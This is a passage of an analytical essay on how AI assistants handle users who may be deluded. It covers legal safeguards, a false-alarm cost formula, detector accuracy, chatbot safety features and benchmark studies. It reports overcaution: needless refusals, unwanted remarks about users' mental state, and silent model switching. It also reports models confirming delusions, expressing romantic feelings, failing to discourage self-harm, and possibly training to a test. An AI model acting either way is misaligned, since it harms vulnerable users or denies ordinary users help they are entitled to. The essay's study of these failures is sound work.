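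When Stefan Priebe and colleagues interviewed English patients a year after an involuntary admission, 40% thought it had been justified. As with people who were grateful for deprogramming, it would be wrong to treat their approval as proof that the decision was right, and just as wrong to ignore it.

### Safeguards, and what an assistant can copy

Because these judgements are so fallible, the law requires procedural safeguards. Solicitors Journal's *B.M. v Spain* describes a case from November 2025 in which almost all of them failed. In May 2021, a Spanish man went from his workplace to a general hospital and then to a psychiatric one. Three days after his admission, a judge approved his detention in a hearing over Zoom. The man had no lawyer, though he had repeatedly asked for one. The court's doctor had apparently never examined him and repeated the hospital's preliminary diagnosis, "psychotic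 symptomatology to be determined". The judge did not explain why the man couldn't be treated as an outpatient. The European Court of Human Rights found that Spain had violated his right to liberty and awarded him €5,000, plus costs.

An assistant would make the same mistake as the court's doctor if it treated its own stored guess about a user as a finding.

| Safeguard | What it does for a patient | What an assistant could offer |
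|---|---|---|
| Examination in person | A doctor sees him and can check his story with others | No equivalent; it can only ask questions |
| Notice | He learns what others propose to do and why | A full version: it can say that it disagrees or is declining, and give its reason |
| A lawyer | Someone independent argues for what he wants | No real equivalent, since a second model would belong to the same company |
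| A hearing | A neutral judge listens to both sides | A partial version: it can hear his reasons first, but it is judging its own case |
| Periodic review | Detention ends unless someone justifies it again | A good version: notes can expire, and it can reassess him afresh |
| Appeal | A higher authority can reverse the decision | Only what the company provides, such as a human reviewer |

An assistant can best copy the safeguards that depend on openness and time. It can't supply an independent person, whose main value is having no stake in the first decision. It therefore shouldn't take any step on its own that would be tolerable only if a doctor had seen the user or a lawyer had spoken for them.

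### Whether milder acts need weaker safeguards

One could reply that an assistant doesn't need a court's procedures because it doesn't detain anyone. European law partly supports this. *The notion of deprivation of liberty*, the European Court of Human Rights' guide to its decisions, explains that restricting someone's movement differs from depriving them of liberty only in degree or intensity, and that the strict rules on detention cover only the latter. The reasoning in *Addington* also supports the reply, because it holds that a standard of proof should reflect how much a mistake would harm the person who suffers it. If the assistant says once that it doubts the man's story and turns out to be wrong, he has lost a minute and perhaps some goodwill. Requiring clear and convincing evidence before it could express that doubt would make honesty almost impossible.

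But a mild act can become serious if it is repeated. The same guide tells judges to consider the type, duration, effects and manner of a measure, and to assess several measures together. An assistant that raises the man's supposed illness in every conversation for three months intrudes on him much more than one that raises it once.

The assistant should therefore need more evidence for more serious acts, but the mildness of an act shouldn't weaken every safeguard equally. Telling the user what it is doing takes almost no effort, so the assistant should do so even when the act is mild. Reviewing its own earlier judgement takes only slightly more. A hearing before a neutral person takes much more time and effort, and it would be absurd to require one for a single sentence of disagreement. A hearing would be reasonable before a company closed the man's account or contacted his family without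 his agreement, unless someone was in immediate danger. Passing his messages to the police is a serious act because it could lead to his detention.

### Applying the tests to the man and his neighbours

The man in the neighbour case believes roughly what Donaldson believed, and that belief alone would not justify detaining him. The letter might change this, because a "final warning" could mean a complaint to the landlord or a promise to hurt someone. Courts look for evidence like Addington's threats and assaults, so the assistant should watch for similar signs, such as a deadline, a weapon, a previous fight or growing anger. It can ask him directly what he'll do if the neighbours ignore the letter. If he says he'll call a lawyer, the assistant has little evidence of danger, but if he says they won't get another chance, it has good reason to act for the neighbours' sake, whatever his mental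 state.

He may also be in danger himself. If he has stopped drinking tap water and buys bottles instead, he is managing. But if he has stopped eating because he thinks all his food is poisoned, he could eventually meet the test of grave disability, and the assistant should treat this as more urgent than the letter.

His capacity is a separate matter, and it differs between decisions. He may understand that a threatening letter could bring the police to his door, yet be unable to weigh the possibility that his neighbours are innocent. That would cast doubt on his capacity to decide about the letter, but not on his capacity to decide about his rent or his doctor. The assistant can decline to write a threat without deciding whether he has capacity, and lacking capacity does not in itself make a man dangerous.

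### Applying them to the woman's fast

Nobody else is at risk in the prophet case, so the questions are whether she has capacity and how much danger she is in. The danger depends on how many days she plans to fast, whether she will drink, whether she takes insulin or other medicines, and whether she is pregnant, all of which the assistant can ask about. A day without food is safe for most healthy adults, but several days without water can kill. If she wants to die, the danger is of a different kind, and the assistant shouldn't miss it because she uses religious language.

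The law would start by presuming that she can decide. Many people would think a long fast unwise, but under the English Act an unwise choice alone doesn't show incapacity. Her belief that God will protect her doesn't show it either, because C also expected God's help and the judge still respected his refusal. The assistant could give her the medical facts and ask her to describe, in her own words, what might happen on the tenth day. If she can explain the risk and accepts it for the sake of her faith, she is probably using the information. If she insists that her body no longer needs water and can't consider that she might be mistaken, there is reason to doubt her capacity for this decision, though not for others.

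She may also be able to choose to begin the fast but later lose the capacity to decide whether to continue, because dehydration and lack of food can cloud a person's thinking. Before she starts, the assistant can suggest that she decide which symptoms would make her stop, and that she ask someone from her church to visit every day and hold her to that decision. That person can see whether she is confused or faint, and call an ambulance if she is.

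## How sure an assistant must be, and the cost of false alarms

Courts demand stronger evidence when a mistake would do more harm, and an assistant can follow the same principle. It has to weigh how likely the user is to be deluded, how much good an intervention would do if he is, and how much harm it would do if he isn't. An intervention is a false alarm when the assistant wrongly treats someone as unwell or deluded.

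### A rule for acting under doubt

Let p be the probability that the user has a delusion. Let b be the benefit of intervening if he has one and c the harm of intervening if he doesn't, both compared with carrying on as normal. An intervention can be anything from a question about sleep to ending the conversation, and each has its own b and c.

1. With probability p the user is deluded and the intervention brings a benefit of b, so the expected benefit is p × b.
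2. With probability 1 − p he isn't deluded and the intervention costs c, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × c.
3. Intervening is worthwhile when the expected benefit is larger: p × b > (1 − p) × c.
4. Adding p × c to both sides gives p × (c + b) > c.
5. Dividing both sides by c + b gives p > c / (c + b).

The assistant should act when the chance of a delusion is greater than c / (b + c), where c is the harm of a false alarm and b is the benefit of acting on a real delusion. If b and c are equal, it should act only when a delusion is more likely than not. If b is far larger than c, a small chance is enough. Only the ratio of b to c matters, so nobody has to choose a unit for measuring them.

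The benefit, b, is the harm that the intervention would prevent, minus the wrong done by overriding the user's request. In the neighbour case, a warning does the man little good if he would ignore it, however ill he is. He has also asked the assistant not to argue, and overriding that request wrongs him to some degree even if he is deluded.

### An illustrative example

OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If all of them were deluded, that would be 700 people in every million users. To use invented rates, suppose a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would correctly flag 630 people and wrongly flag 9,993, so only about 6% of the people it flags would be deluded.

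Now suppose that a gentle question, such as "How have you been sleeping?", does 1 unit of harm if the flag is wrong and 20 units of good if it is right. Its threshold is 1/21, or about 5%, so the assistant may ask everyone the detector flags. Refusing to continue does 5 units of harm if the flag is wrong and the same good if it is right. Its threshold is 5/25, or 20%, so a flag alone doesn't justify it. A flag alone would justify refusing if the detector wrongly flagged only 0.1% of other users.

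| | 1% wrongly flagged | 0.1% wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 630 | 630 |
| False flags | 9,993 | 999 |
| Share of flagged users who are deluded | About 6% | About 39% |
| Asking all of them the question | Net gain of about 2,600 | Net gain of about 11,600 |
| Refusing all of them | Net loss of about 37,400 | Net gain of about 7,600 |

The first detector correctly clears 99% of users who aren't deluded, but about 94% of its alarms are false because those users outnumber the deluded ones by more than 1,400 to one. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Catching the 70 deluded users the detector misses would raise the share of correct alarms only from about 6% to 6.5%.

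The result also depends heavily on prevalence, and *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (2026) advises caution about the published rates. A researcher interviewed in Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026) complains that people apply the label whenever AI is involved. If the true prevalence were ten times lower, fewer than 1% of flagged users would be deluded, and even the gentle question would fail the test.

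To estimate the chance that a particular user is delusional, an assistant should start with how common delusions are among people like him. Delusions are surely more common among people who ask for help with a final warning to someone they think is poisoning them than among all ChatGPT users. But nobody has measured how much more common, so the assistant has to guess.

### What the calculation leaves out

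The rule compares one intervention with doing nothing, but an assistant usually has several to choose from. In the example, the question is always better than the refusal because it has the same benefit and a lower cost. The refusal makes sense only if it does something extra, such as preventing a threatening letter from being written. If that raised the refusal's benefit to 40, its benefit would be 20 higher than the question's and its cost 4 higher, so the assistant should prefer it once the chance of a delusion exceeded 4/24, or about 17%.

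An assistant will also get evidence beyond a single flag. In the example, the flag multiplies the odds of a delusion by 90, from about 1 to 1,400 to about 1 to 16. Suppose the man then mentions that he hasn't slept for four nights, and that this is five times as common among deluded users as among the other users the detector flags. The odds rise to about 5 to 16, a probability of 24%, which is enough for the refusal. A laboratory report confirming poison in his water would lower the probability.

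*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) notes that each reply in a conversation can look harmless even when the conversation as a whole shows someone becoming psychotic. An assistant that judges one message at a time will miss this. It can also make the opposite mistake and count the same clue repeatedly. Ten messages about one neighbour's cough are little more evidence than one message, and a strange remark that the assistant itself encouraged is weak evidence about the user. An assistant that treated every odd sentence as new evidence would eventually judge almost anyone to be ill.

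When a user's actions could harm other people, the probability that matters is the chance of that harm. For the man's letter, this is the chance that it will hurt someone, whether or not he is deluded. But if he is right about the poison and the assistant talks him out of going to the police, that false alarm could also harm the rest of his household.

Some values may not be open to trade-offs. If freedom of thought is absolute, manipulating someone out of a belief is never justified, however likely the belief is to be a delusion. The same may be true of lying to a user. An assistant could respect such limits by ruling out the forbidden acts first and using the formula only to choose among the rest.

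Fairness is another problem, because adding up harms and benefits hides who is harmed and who benefits. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of users on average might flag 30% of a religious minority that makes up 2% of users, and only 0.4% of everyone else. The totals in the table would be the same, but members of that minority would regularly have to defend their sanity to an assistant.

### How accurate detectors are

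In published tests, some models do far worse than the detector in the example. In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) invented 30 users based on 40 real cases and had a language model play them in conversations with six chatbots. Each user appeared in two versions, one distressed and deluded, the other only distressed. The researchers then told four of the chatbots, all open-weight models, to judge before each reply whether the user was deluded.

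Meta's Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 62% of the messages in the distress-only version. A flag from this model can raise the odds of a delusion by at most a factor of 1.6, compared with 90 in the example. OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of the delusional messages. Qwen3-30B, the best of the four models, scored 0.87 on F1, which penalizes both missed cases and false flags and equals 1 for a perfect detector.

The first two are small models. The researchers didn't run this test on the study's two commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, because those models' replies were already nearly always safe. The distress-only users also had no unusual beliefs, so the 62% is a rate for people who are merely upset. The rate for a contented Druid or for the woman in the prophet case could be higher or lower.

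*Automated Detection and Classification of Delusion-related Content in Naturalistic Audio Diaries* (Chen, Tauscher and colleagues, 2026) tested three larger open models on transcripts of 122 diary entries recorded by Americans with at least moderate persecutory ideas. A majority vote among the models scored 0.87 for detecting a delusion. The two clinical psychologists who labelled the diaries agreed on whether a delusion was present only 61.8% of the time, and a third expert settled the disagreements. Everyone in the study had persecutory ideas, so we can't infer from the score how often the models would flag ordinary users.

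In the study, models given only a list of categories assigned too many kinds of delusion. Detailed instructions that included rules for when not to use a label raised the share of correct labels from 52–60% to 67–75%. Voting worked better than having two models debate the cases they disagreed on, because a model with the right answer sometimes changed it during the debate.

In one such debate, the speaker felt that people were searching online for information to use against them, but admitted that such thoughts were irrational. The experts had labelled this a persecutory delusion, and one model agreed. The other objected that someone with so much doubt has no fixed conviction, and the first model conceded. Chen and colleagues count this as an error, but the objection was good under the DSM's definition, so a detector's measured accuracy depends partly on which definition its graders used.

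High accuracy in a test can also mislead when ill people are far more common in the test than in real life. *Cognitive Policy-Driven LLM for Diagnosis and Intervention of Cognitive Distortions* (2026) describes an emotional-support chatbot that switches to crisis mode when it detects danger. The chatbot caught 80.7% of 938 high-risk samples and wrongly flagged 3.05% of normal ones. The paper reports that 96% of the chatbot's alarms were correct and concludes that an alarm almost certainly indicates a real risk.

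Together, the three figures imply that about half the samples were high-risk. If 0.07% of users were at risk, the same system would correctly flag 565 people in a million and wrongly flag about 30,500, so about 2% of its alarms would be correct. The system detects crises, not delusions, but the same arithmetic applies to any detector of something rare.

Even with a perfect detector, an assistant would still have to decide how to respond. When OpenAI asked clinicians to judge whether replies in sensitive conversations were desirable, the clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

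### Deaths, lawsuits and the pressure to intervene

By the second half of 2025, AI companies had strong reasons to accept more false alarms. Megan Garcia had sued Character Technologies over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had grown attached to one of its chatbots. In August, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his suicide. The same month, a man in Old Greenwich, Connecticut, killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT had supported his suspicions about her. Jacob Irwin later sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his belief that he had made a breakthrough in physics. Aquilina and colleagues cite the Old Greenwich killing and the Garcia and Irwin lawsuits, whose allegations no court had ruled on.

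Such cases suggest that a benefit of 20 may be much too low. If refusing to continue had a benefit of 1,000 and its downside stayed at 5, the threshold would be about 0.5%, and the assistant should refuse everyone the first detector flagged. But this would be justified only if refusing prevented that much harm. A user might take his belief to another chatbot, or lose the only place where he had mentioned thoughts of suicide.

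Mistakes also affect a company differently from its users. A missed case can bring the company a lawsuit and terrible publicity, while a false alarm usually brings a complaint or, at most, the loss of a subscription. A company that counts avoiding lawsuits as a benefit of intervening will intervene more often than is good for its users, and one that cares mainly about keeping people talking will intervene too rarely.

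### Claude's long conversation reminder

In 2025 Anthropic began adding a block of instructions to users' messages in long conversations with Claude. According to the prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 in Anthropic's *System prompts*, a "long conversation reminder" may appear at the end of the person's message because Claude may forget its instructions over a long conversation. Claude should follow the reminder when it is relevant and otherwise continue normally.

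Fitzgerald's *The Long Conversation Problem* quotes passages of the reminder that match the published prompt for Claude Opus 4.1. Under that prompt, Claude should evaluate theories critically and point out errors instead of praising them. It should also look for signs of "mania, psychosis, dissociation, or loss of attachment with reality". If Claude notices any, it should avoid reinforcing the beliefs, share its concerns openly and perhaps suggest a professional or a trusted person. Under the same prompt, Claude should stay alert to growing detachment "even if the conversation begins with seemingly harmless thinking".

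Anthropic's worry about long conversations was reasonable, since Allan Brooks spent 300 hours talking to ChatGPT about his supposed discoveries. But novelists and programmers also have long conversations, so length alone is weak evidence of a delusion. Fitzgerald, who writes about design and AI, complains that the reminder Claude received in long conversations appeared whatever the subject. Users could read it in Claude's displayed reasoning, and he describes Claude turning from a collaborator into a suspicious critic. One user he quotes said that every long conversation ended up being about the reminders.

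Fitzgerald offers no measurements, and some of his demands conflict. He wants safety instructions to work invisibly, but also wants users to know about them, consent to them and be able to opt out. Hiding the reminder might have spared some users an insult, but it would also have concealed why Claude's manner had changed.

The two halves of the instructions also carry different risks. Looking for symptoms requires a judgement about the person who proposed the theory, so a mistake there is more insulting than a mistake in criticising the theory itself.

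Anthropic later changed the wording. According to its *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4.5* (2026), in the prompt of 24 November 2025 it told Claude to act on signs that someone "is" unknowingly experiencing such symptoms, where the earlier version had "may" be. It also dropped the phrase about seemingly harmless thinking and added that reasonable disagreements with Claude don't count as detachment from reality. This addition addresses false alarms in which the assistant takes a user's disagreement as a symptom.

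The November 2026 version, in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), keeps that sentence and adds that Claude can't diagnose anyone and can validate a person's emotions without validating false beliefs. The reminder still exists. These documents may not show everything Claude receives, because, as the programmer Simon Willison notes in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (2026), important parts of its instructions remain unpublished.

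### ChatGPT's switch to another model

In September 2025, ChatGPT users noticed that a different model from the one they had chosen was answering some of their messages. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that OpenAI was testing a new safety system. It could switch to a reasoning model or a version of GPT-5 when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". Each switch was temporary and applied to a single message, and ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

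Many paying customers were furious. Nield reports in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that they couldn't turn the system off and that it wasn't clear when a switch had happened. One wrote that adults "deserve to choose the model that fits their workflow" and complained of "silent overrides". Nield compares this to watching television with the parental controls locked on when there are no children in the house.

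OpenAI had some evidence that switching would help. In October 2025 it reported that clinicians found 39% fewer undesirable replies from its updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o in difficult conversations about mental health. On an automated test of more than 1,000 such conversations, the update met the company's standard 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the previous GPT-5. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, objects in *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts* that meeting OpenAI's standard doesn't show that the standard is right. He also suspects that such a large jump partly reflects training for the test.

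The new model may have been better for people in crisis, but the trigger was very broad. Grief, divorce and a difficult mother are emotional topics, and most people who raise them aren't deluded. A false alarm would do little harm if the replacement gave an equally useful answer, so a low threshold might be justified. Switching models secretly is harder to defend, because a one-line notice would have been easy for OpenAI to add, and a user who doesn't know about a switch has no reason to ask which model is active.

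Anthropic uses a similar switch for other subjects, including cybersecurity. The Anthropic prompt quotes the company as saying that it tuned the system conservatively, so the system will sometimes catch harmless requests, but that it triggers on average in less than 5% of sessions. That figure includes justified switches, so false alarms occur in at most that share of sessions. A comparable figure for emotional topics would let users judge whether the complaints of 2025 were about a common problem.

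### "Stop. Take a breath."

In the next episode, users of GPT-5.2 Instant, a ChatGPT model, complained that it tried to calm them down when they only wanted information. This involved no switch and often no refusal. Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT’s New Update Will ‘Reduce the Cringe’ Factor* reports that people on Reddit felt "infantilized" by advice to take a breath or stop spiralling, and that some cancelled their subscriptions.

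OpenAI accepted much of the criticism in *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), its 3 March announcement of GPT-5.2 Instant's successor. It said GPT-5.2 Instant could seem overbearing or make "unwarranted assumptions about user intent or emotions", and that the new model would use fewer phrases like "Stop. Take a breath." In the company's example, a user asks why they can't find love in San Francisco. The old model begins by assuring them that they aren't broken, though they hadn't suggested they were. The new model starts with the city's dating scene, but still says the problem usually isn't a personal failing.

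OpenAI also acknowledged that the old model sometimes refused questions it could safely answer, or answered only after a long preamble about safety. For example, when asked to calculate an arrow's path in a long-distance archery scenario, it first explained at length what it wouldn't do.

One needless "take a breath" does very little harm, but saying it habitually can still be a mistake. If an assistant said it to everyone, regardless of any sign of trouble, the chance that a given listener was deluded would be only 0.07%. By the formula, the benefit to a deluded user would then have to be more than 1,400 times the harm to anyone else to justify the habit. The phrase may also help people in ordinary distress, which is much more common than delusion, but users' complaints suggest that it often makes things worse, even for people who are upset.

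### What studies of over-caution have measured

Complaints show that false alarms happen and how they feel to users, but not how often they occur. People who found a warning useful rarely post about it on Reddit. Some of the angriest users may also have received a warranted warning, because a person with a delusion is likely to object when an assistant questions it. And some false alarms produce no complaint, for instance when a user believes the assistant and begins to doubt his own mind.

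Researchers have mostly measured failures to intervene rather than false alarms. The studies of delusions and chatbots listed in *DelusionEval* (2026) largely test whether models confirm or reinforce a delusion. The main measure in *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of 20,000 real conversations with a mental health chatbot, is the share of users with suicidal thoughts or self-injury who received no crisis resources. A model could get a perfect score on that measure by giving every user a helpline number.

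Anthropic's *Protecting well-being of users* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 refused 0.075% of harmless requests, and two other models refused none. In longer test conversations, which penalised both refusing too much and sharing too much, Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of scenarios and Sonnet 4.5 in 78%. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 also rarely refused harmless requests about sensitive topics.

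These results are reassuring about refusals, but few of the complaints about the reminder or GPT-5.2's tone were about refusals. An assistant that answers every question but adds an unwanted remark about the user's mental state would score perfectly on a test that counts only refusals.

False alarms also harm some users more than the average user. *The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment* (2025) argues that excessively cautious health advice harms people with health anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder, who may take every suggestion to see a doctor as confirmation of their fears. Defenders of caution say it minimises harm across the whole population, but the paper objects that this treats the suffering of a vulnerable minority as acceptable. It also argues that better use of context could reduce that suffering without endangering others. The paper doesn't measure these harms, but its argument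 shows why one value of c won't fit every user.

A detector could also easily misread messages from autistic users. In *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words* (2026), one user describes typing that they were overwhelmed at a public pool and needed help, and getting the practical support they wanted. Another joked that "either ChatGPT is autistic or I am really AI", which a detector might take literally and flag as a delusion. But Jacob Irwin is autistic too, so an assistant can't protect autistic users just by ignoring signs of trouble in them.

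*How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* (2026) challenges the idea that models are broadly patronising towards neurodivergent people. When a user asked how to force themselves to "act more normal" in meetings, two models accepted the request and gave practical advice. After the researchers described the user as neurodivergent and added explicit instructions not to encourage conformity, both models rejected the goal of acting normal. Many users would welcome that answer, but it overrides this user's request, so instructions meant to protect a group can themselves be mildly paternalistic. The test didn't examine whether models mistake neurodivergence for delusion.

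Users outside the West face a related risk. *PsychiatryBench* (2025), a test of models' psychiatric knowledge, relies mostly on Western sources, particularly American textbooks, and warns that a high score doesn't show that a model is ready for use in other cultures. Belief in witchcraft is common in much of West Africa, so a user in Accra who blames his illness on a jealous relative may be saying something his neighbors would accept, even though an American casebook might list the same statement as a sign of persecutory delusions.

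Aquilina and colleagues' method of matched conversations could measure false alarms if the controls were people with unusual but shared beliefs. One user would say that God had told her to fast, as her church teaches. Another would say the same after a week without sleep and a break with her congregation. Researchers could then count how often an assistant expressed concern about each woman's mental health, and check whether it did so more often when the first woman was Pentecostal than when she was Catholic.

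## Resisting, redirecting and refusing: what each response does

An assistant that suspects a delusion has to choose what to say. Psychiatrists have long faced the same choice. Researchers have recorded how psychiatrists respond and tested some of the alternatives in trials.

### How clinicians talk about a delusion

Clinicians try to avoid both agreeing with a delusion, which may strengthen it, and attacking it, which may lead the patient to defend it and trust the clinician less. Aquilina and colleagues call the middle course "non-collusive empathy". The clinician acknowledges the patient's fear without agreeing that anyone is persecuting him, and turns to coping, safety and treatment.

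Zangrilli, Ducci and colleagues (2014), in *How do psychiatrists address delusions in first meetings in acute care?*, recorded meetings between five psychiatrists in Rome and 14 newly admitted patients, then sorted the psychiatrists' 296 statements about delusions by purpose.

| What the psychiatrist did | Statements |
|---|---|
| Asked what the patient believed and why | 127 |
| Challenged the belief | 76 |
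| Suggested another explanation | 41 |
| Asked about feelings | 24 |
| Asked how the belief affected the patient's behaviour | 15 |
| Discussed why the patient was in hospital | 13 |

The paper describes questioning a belief's validity as the less common approach, but challenges and alternative explanations make up 40% of the statements. So these psychiatrists disagreed with their patients, though they also asked many questions.

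The psychiatrist's questions revealed that one patient, who believed that worms were eating their body, had put hydrochloric acid on their skin to kill the worms. An assistant that declined to discuss the worms would never have found this out. Another patient agreed that their belief faded when they felt relaxed, which gave the doctor something to work on without first settling whether the belief was true.

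Avoiding the subject can also damage the relationship. Zangrilli and colleagues cite earlier research on outpatient appointments where patients kept trying to talk about their delusions and psychiatrists tended to avoid the discussion because it led to disagreement.

### Therapy that examines the belief with the patient's consent

In cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) for psychosis, the therapist and patient examine the belief directly. They treat it as one possible explanation of what has happened, look for others, and work out how to tell them apart. The patient has agreed to this and can stop at any time.

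The average benefit of CBT for delusions is small. Trials often report benefit as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups divided by the typical spread of scores. Freeman, Emsley and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of a theoretically driven cognitive therapy (the Feeling Safe Programme)*, put the effect of CBT on delusions at about 0.3, compared with 1.56 for CBT aimed at social anxiety. At 0.3, a randomly chosen patient who had the therapy would do better than one who didn't about 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect.

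Some critics think even this is too generous. When Sameer Jauhar and colleagues pooled trials in 2014, the benefit for delusions and hallucinations almost disappeared in trials whose assessors didn't know who had received the therapy. Two other trials compared CBT with befriending, in which a therapist has friendly conversations with the patient, mostly about everyday topics. Neither found a difference at the end of treatment, though one found CBT more effective at a nine-month follow-up.

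Freeman and colleagues tried to get better results with a therapy called Feeling Safe. They regard a persecutory delusion as an unfounded belief about a threat, kept going by worry, poor sleep, low self-confidence, hearing voices, hasty reasoning and constant precautions. The therapist works on these problems one at a time. The patient then enters feared situations without the usual precautions and learns that the situations are safe. Patients choose which problems to work on and in what order (*Learning How to Improve the Treatment of Persecutory Delusions*).

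The trial randomly assigned 130 patients with persistent persecutory delusions to six months of either Feeling Safe or befriending, with the same psychologists giving both. At the end, the Feeling Safe group's conviction in their delusions was 10.7 points lower on a 100-point scale than the befriending group's, an effect size of 0.86. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 19.8 points, so the advantage may be slight.

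The effect size also makes the change in conviction look larger than it was, because the researchers divided the difference by the spread of the starting scores. That spread was narrow, about 12 points, because they admitted only patients with at least 60% conviction. With the 20-point spread they had assumed when planning the trial, the same difference would give an effect size of about 0.5. That would still be a good result against an active comparison, but the average patient didn't simply abandon the delusion.

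An assistant can copy part of this therapy by helping the man in the neighbour case to sleep without settling whether anyone is poisoning him. It can't copy the last stage, in which a therapist encourages a patient to drop his precautions, because the therapist has good grounds for thinking the patient is safe and the assistant doesn't. If it told the man to drink his tap water and see what happened, it would be risking his health. *Efficacy of a 6-month supported online programme (Feeling Safer)* describes a trial of an online version of the therapy, which should show how much of the benefit remains without in-person treatment.

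### Does direct challenge drive people away?

A psychiatrist in Rome asked one patient whether they might be exaggerating or wrong, and the patient replied, "I am not wrong at all." Patients sometimes defended themselves even when a psychiatrist gently suggested another explanation. Defending a belief doesn't mean a patient has withdrawn, and the recordings cover only the first meeting, so they can't show whether challenged patients went on to trust their doctors less or refuse treatment.

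Other evidence suggests that challenging delusions is often useless. *Recent Work on the Nature and Development of Delusions* describes a woman who believed that a man loved her and meant to propose. She went on believing it even after he told her by telephone that he didn't love her. In an experiment described in *Belief Revision and Delusions*, deluded patients with schizophrenia watched a picture of a mermaid appear piece by piece. They were slower than other people to give up early guesses such as "a fish", even though the picture had nothing to do with them personally.

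The type of delusion may matter too. *Individual factors predicted to influence outcome in group CBT for psychosis (CBTp)* suggests that grandiose beliefs respond less to therapy than persecutory ones because they protect self-esteem. It proposes starting with the damage the belief does to relationships. If the amateur in the proof case is deluded, he might be more willing to discuss how resigning would affect his family than a gap in his argument. This is a hypothesis, and finding the gap would still be useful.

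Patients in the Feeling Safe trial, however, attended an average of 19 sessions of a therapy designed to weaken their delusions, compared with 16 for befriending. But they had volunteered and could choose what to work on. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, list the absence of gentle challenge among the dangers of chatbots, because clinicians, relatives and friends normally provide some. The warning about withdrawal is therefore plausible for a blunt attack by a stranger, but it doesn't support a general ban on disagreement.

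### How models respond as a conversation grows

*"AI Psychosis" in Context* tested whether a long delusional conversation makes a model more likely to go along with the delusion. A researcher played Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation, in a 116-turn conversation with an early version of GPT-5. The research team then gave five models none of this conversation, the first 50 turns or all of it, followed by a new message from Lee, such as a question about stopping his medication or cutting off his family. Human raters scored 195 replies from 0 to 3 for risky behaviour, such as confirming the delusion, and for protective behaviour, such as offering another explanation or suggesting help.

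| Model | Average risk | Average safety |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 |

A longer conversation history made some models riskier and others safer. GPT-4o's risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 2.12 with the whole conversation, and Gemini's rose from 0.90 to 2.08. Grok's risk score was already 1.65 on a first message. GPT-5.2's safety score rose from 1.71 to 2.71 after 50 turns because it treated what Lee had said as signs of illness. Claude's safety score rose from 1.96 to 2.79, then fell to 2.47 with the full history.

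Gemini often tried to protect Lee while accepting his delusion. It told him to keep taking his medication because this would preserve his ability to record glitches in the simulation. When he hinted at suicide, it argued that destroying his body would disconnect him from the system. These arguments would stop working as soon as Lee decided that Gemini had misunderstood the simulation. Claude made a similar mistake when it told him that his awakening was real while warning him not to recruit followers.

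The comparison depends on a single invented story and mostly one reply per message. *DelusionEval* instead uses 589 real conversation histories from 18 people whom chatbots had harmed. For each of a user's messages, the model receives the real conversation up to that point and writes the next reply, which another model scores for 16 behaviours. The table gives the results for two groups of these behaviours, delusional (such as endorsing a delusion) and relational (such as expressing romantic feelings).

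| Who wrote the reply | Delusional behaviour | Relational behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot in the original conversation | 86.2% | 67.0% |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 70.0% | 53.4% |
| GPT-4o | 50.3% | 36.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | 11.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11.2% | 7.1% |

The researchers chose harmful stretches of conversation, so these rates don't describe ordinary use. That choice also partly explains why the original replies look so bad. Newer or larger models weren't always better. Claude Opus 4.7 showed relational behaviour in 27.0% of replies, compared with 13.6% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

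Longer histories led to worse results here. An extra 100 messages raised delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points and relational behaviour by about 6. With 350 extra messages, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. This seems to conflict with Lee's conversation, in which GPT-5.2 and Claude improved. One possible reason is that Lee becomes more obviously ill as his story goes on, while a real history may add hundreds of affectionate or ordinary messages that obscure the danger. Developers therefore can't assume a model that recovers well in one long conversation will do so in others.

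### Telling a model that the user may be deluded

Aquilina and colleagues ran 4,200 simulated conversations to find out whether models miss a deluded user's distress or detect it but fail to act on it. Each conversation had 16 turns and ended with talk of self-harm, suicide or harming others. In ordinary use, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the delusion in fewer than 5% of replies, Llama-3.3-70B in 41%, and three smaller open models in 53% to 61%.

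The weak models detected the distress but often failed to act on it. Asked to rate it in the last four turns, they called it moderate in at least 88% of cases, whether or not the user was deluded. During the dangerous final phase, OLMo-3-7B directed users who were distressed but not deluded towards help in 37.2% of replies, and deluded users in only 8.3%. When a model accepted the user's premises for several turns in a row, it tended to make fewer attempts to help later.

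The researchers then tried to fix four of the open models by having them assess the user before each reply and adding the result to their instructions. Assessing distress reduced harmful replies to distressed users, but not to those who were also deluded. Assessing delusion alone didn't reliably fix the problem either. Only a delusion assessment combined with advice on how to respond significantly reduced how far the models confirmed delusions. Even then, the models referred deluded users for help less often than other distressed users.

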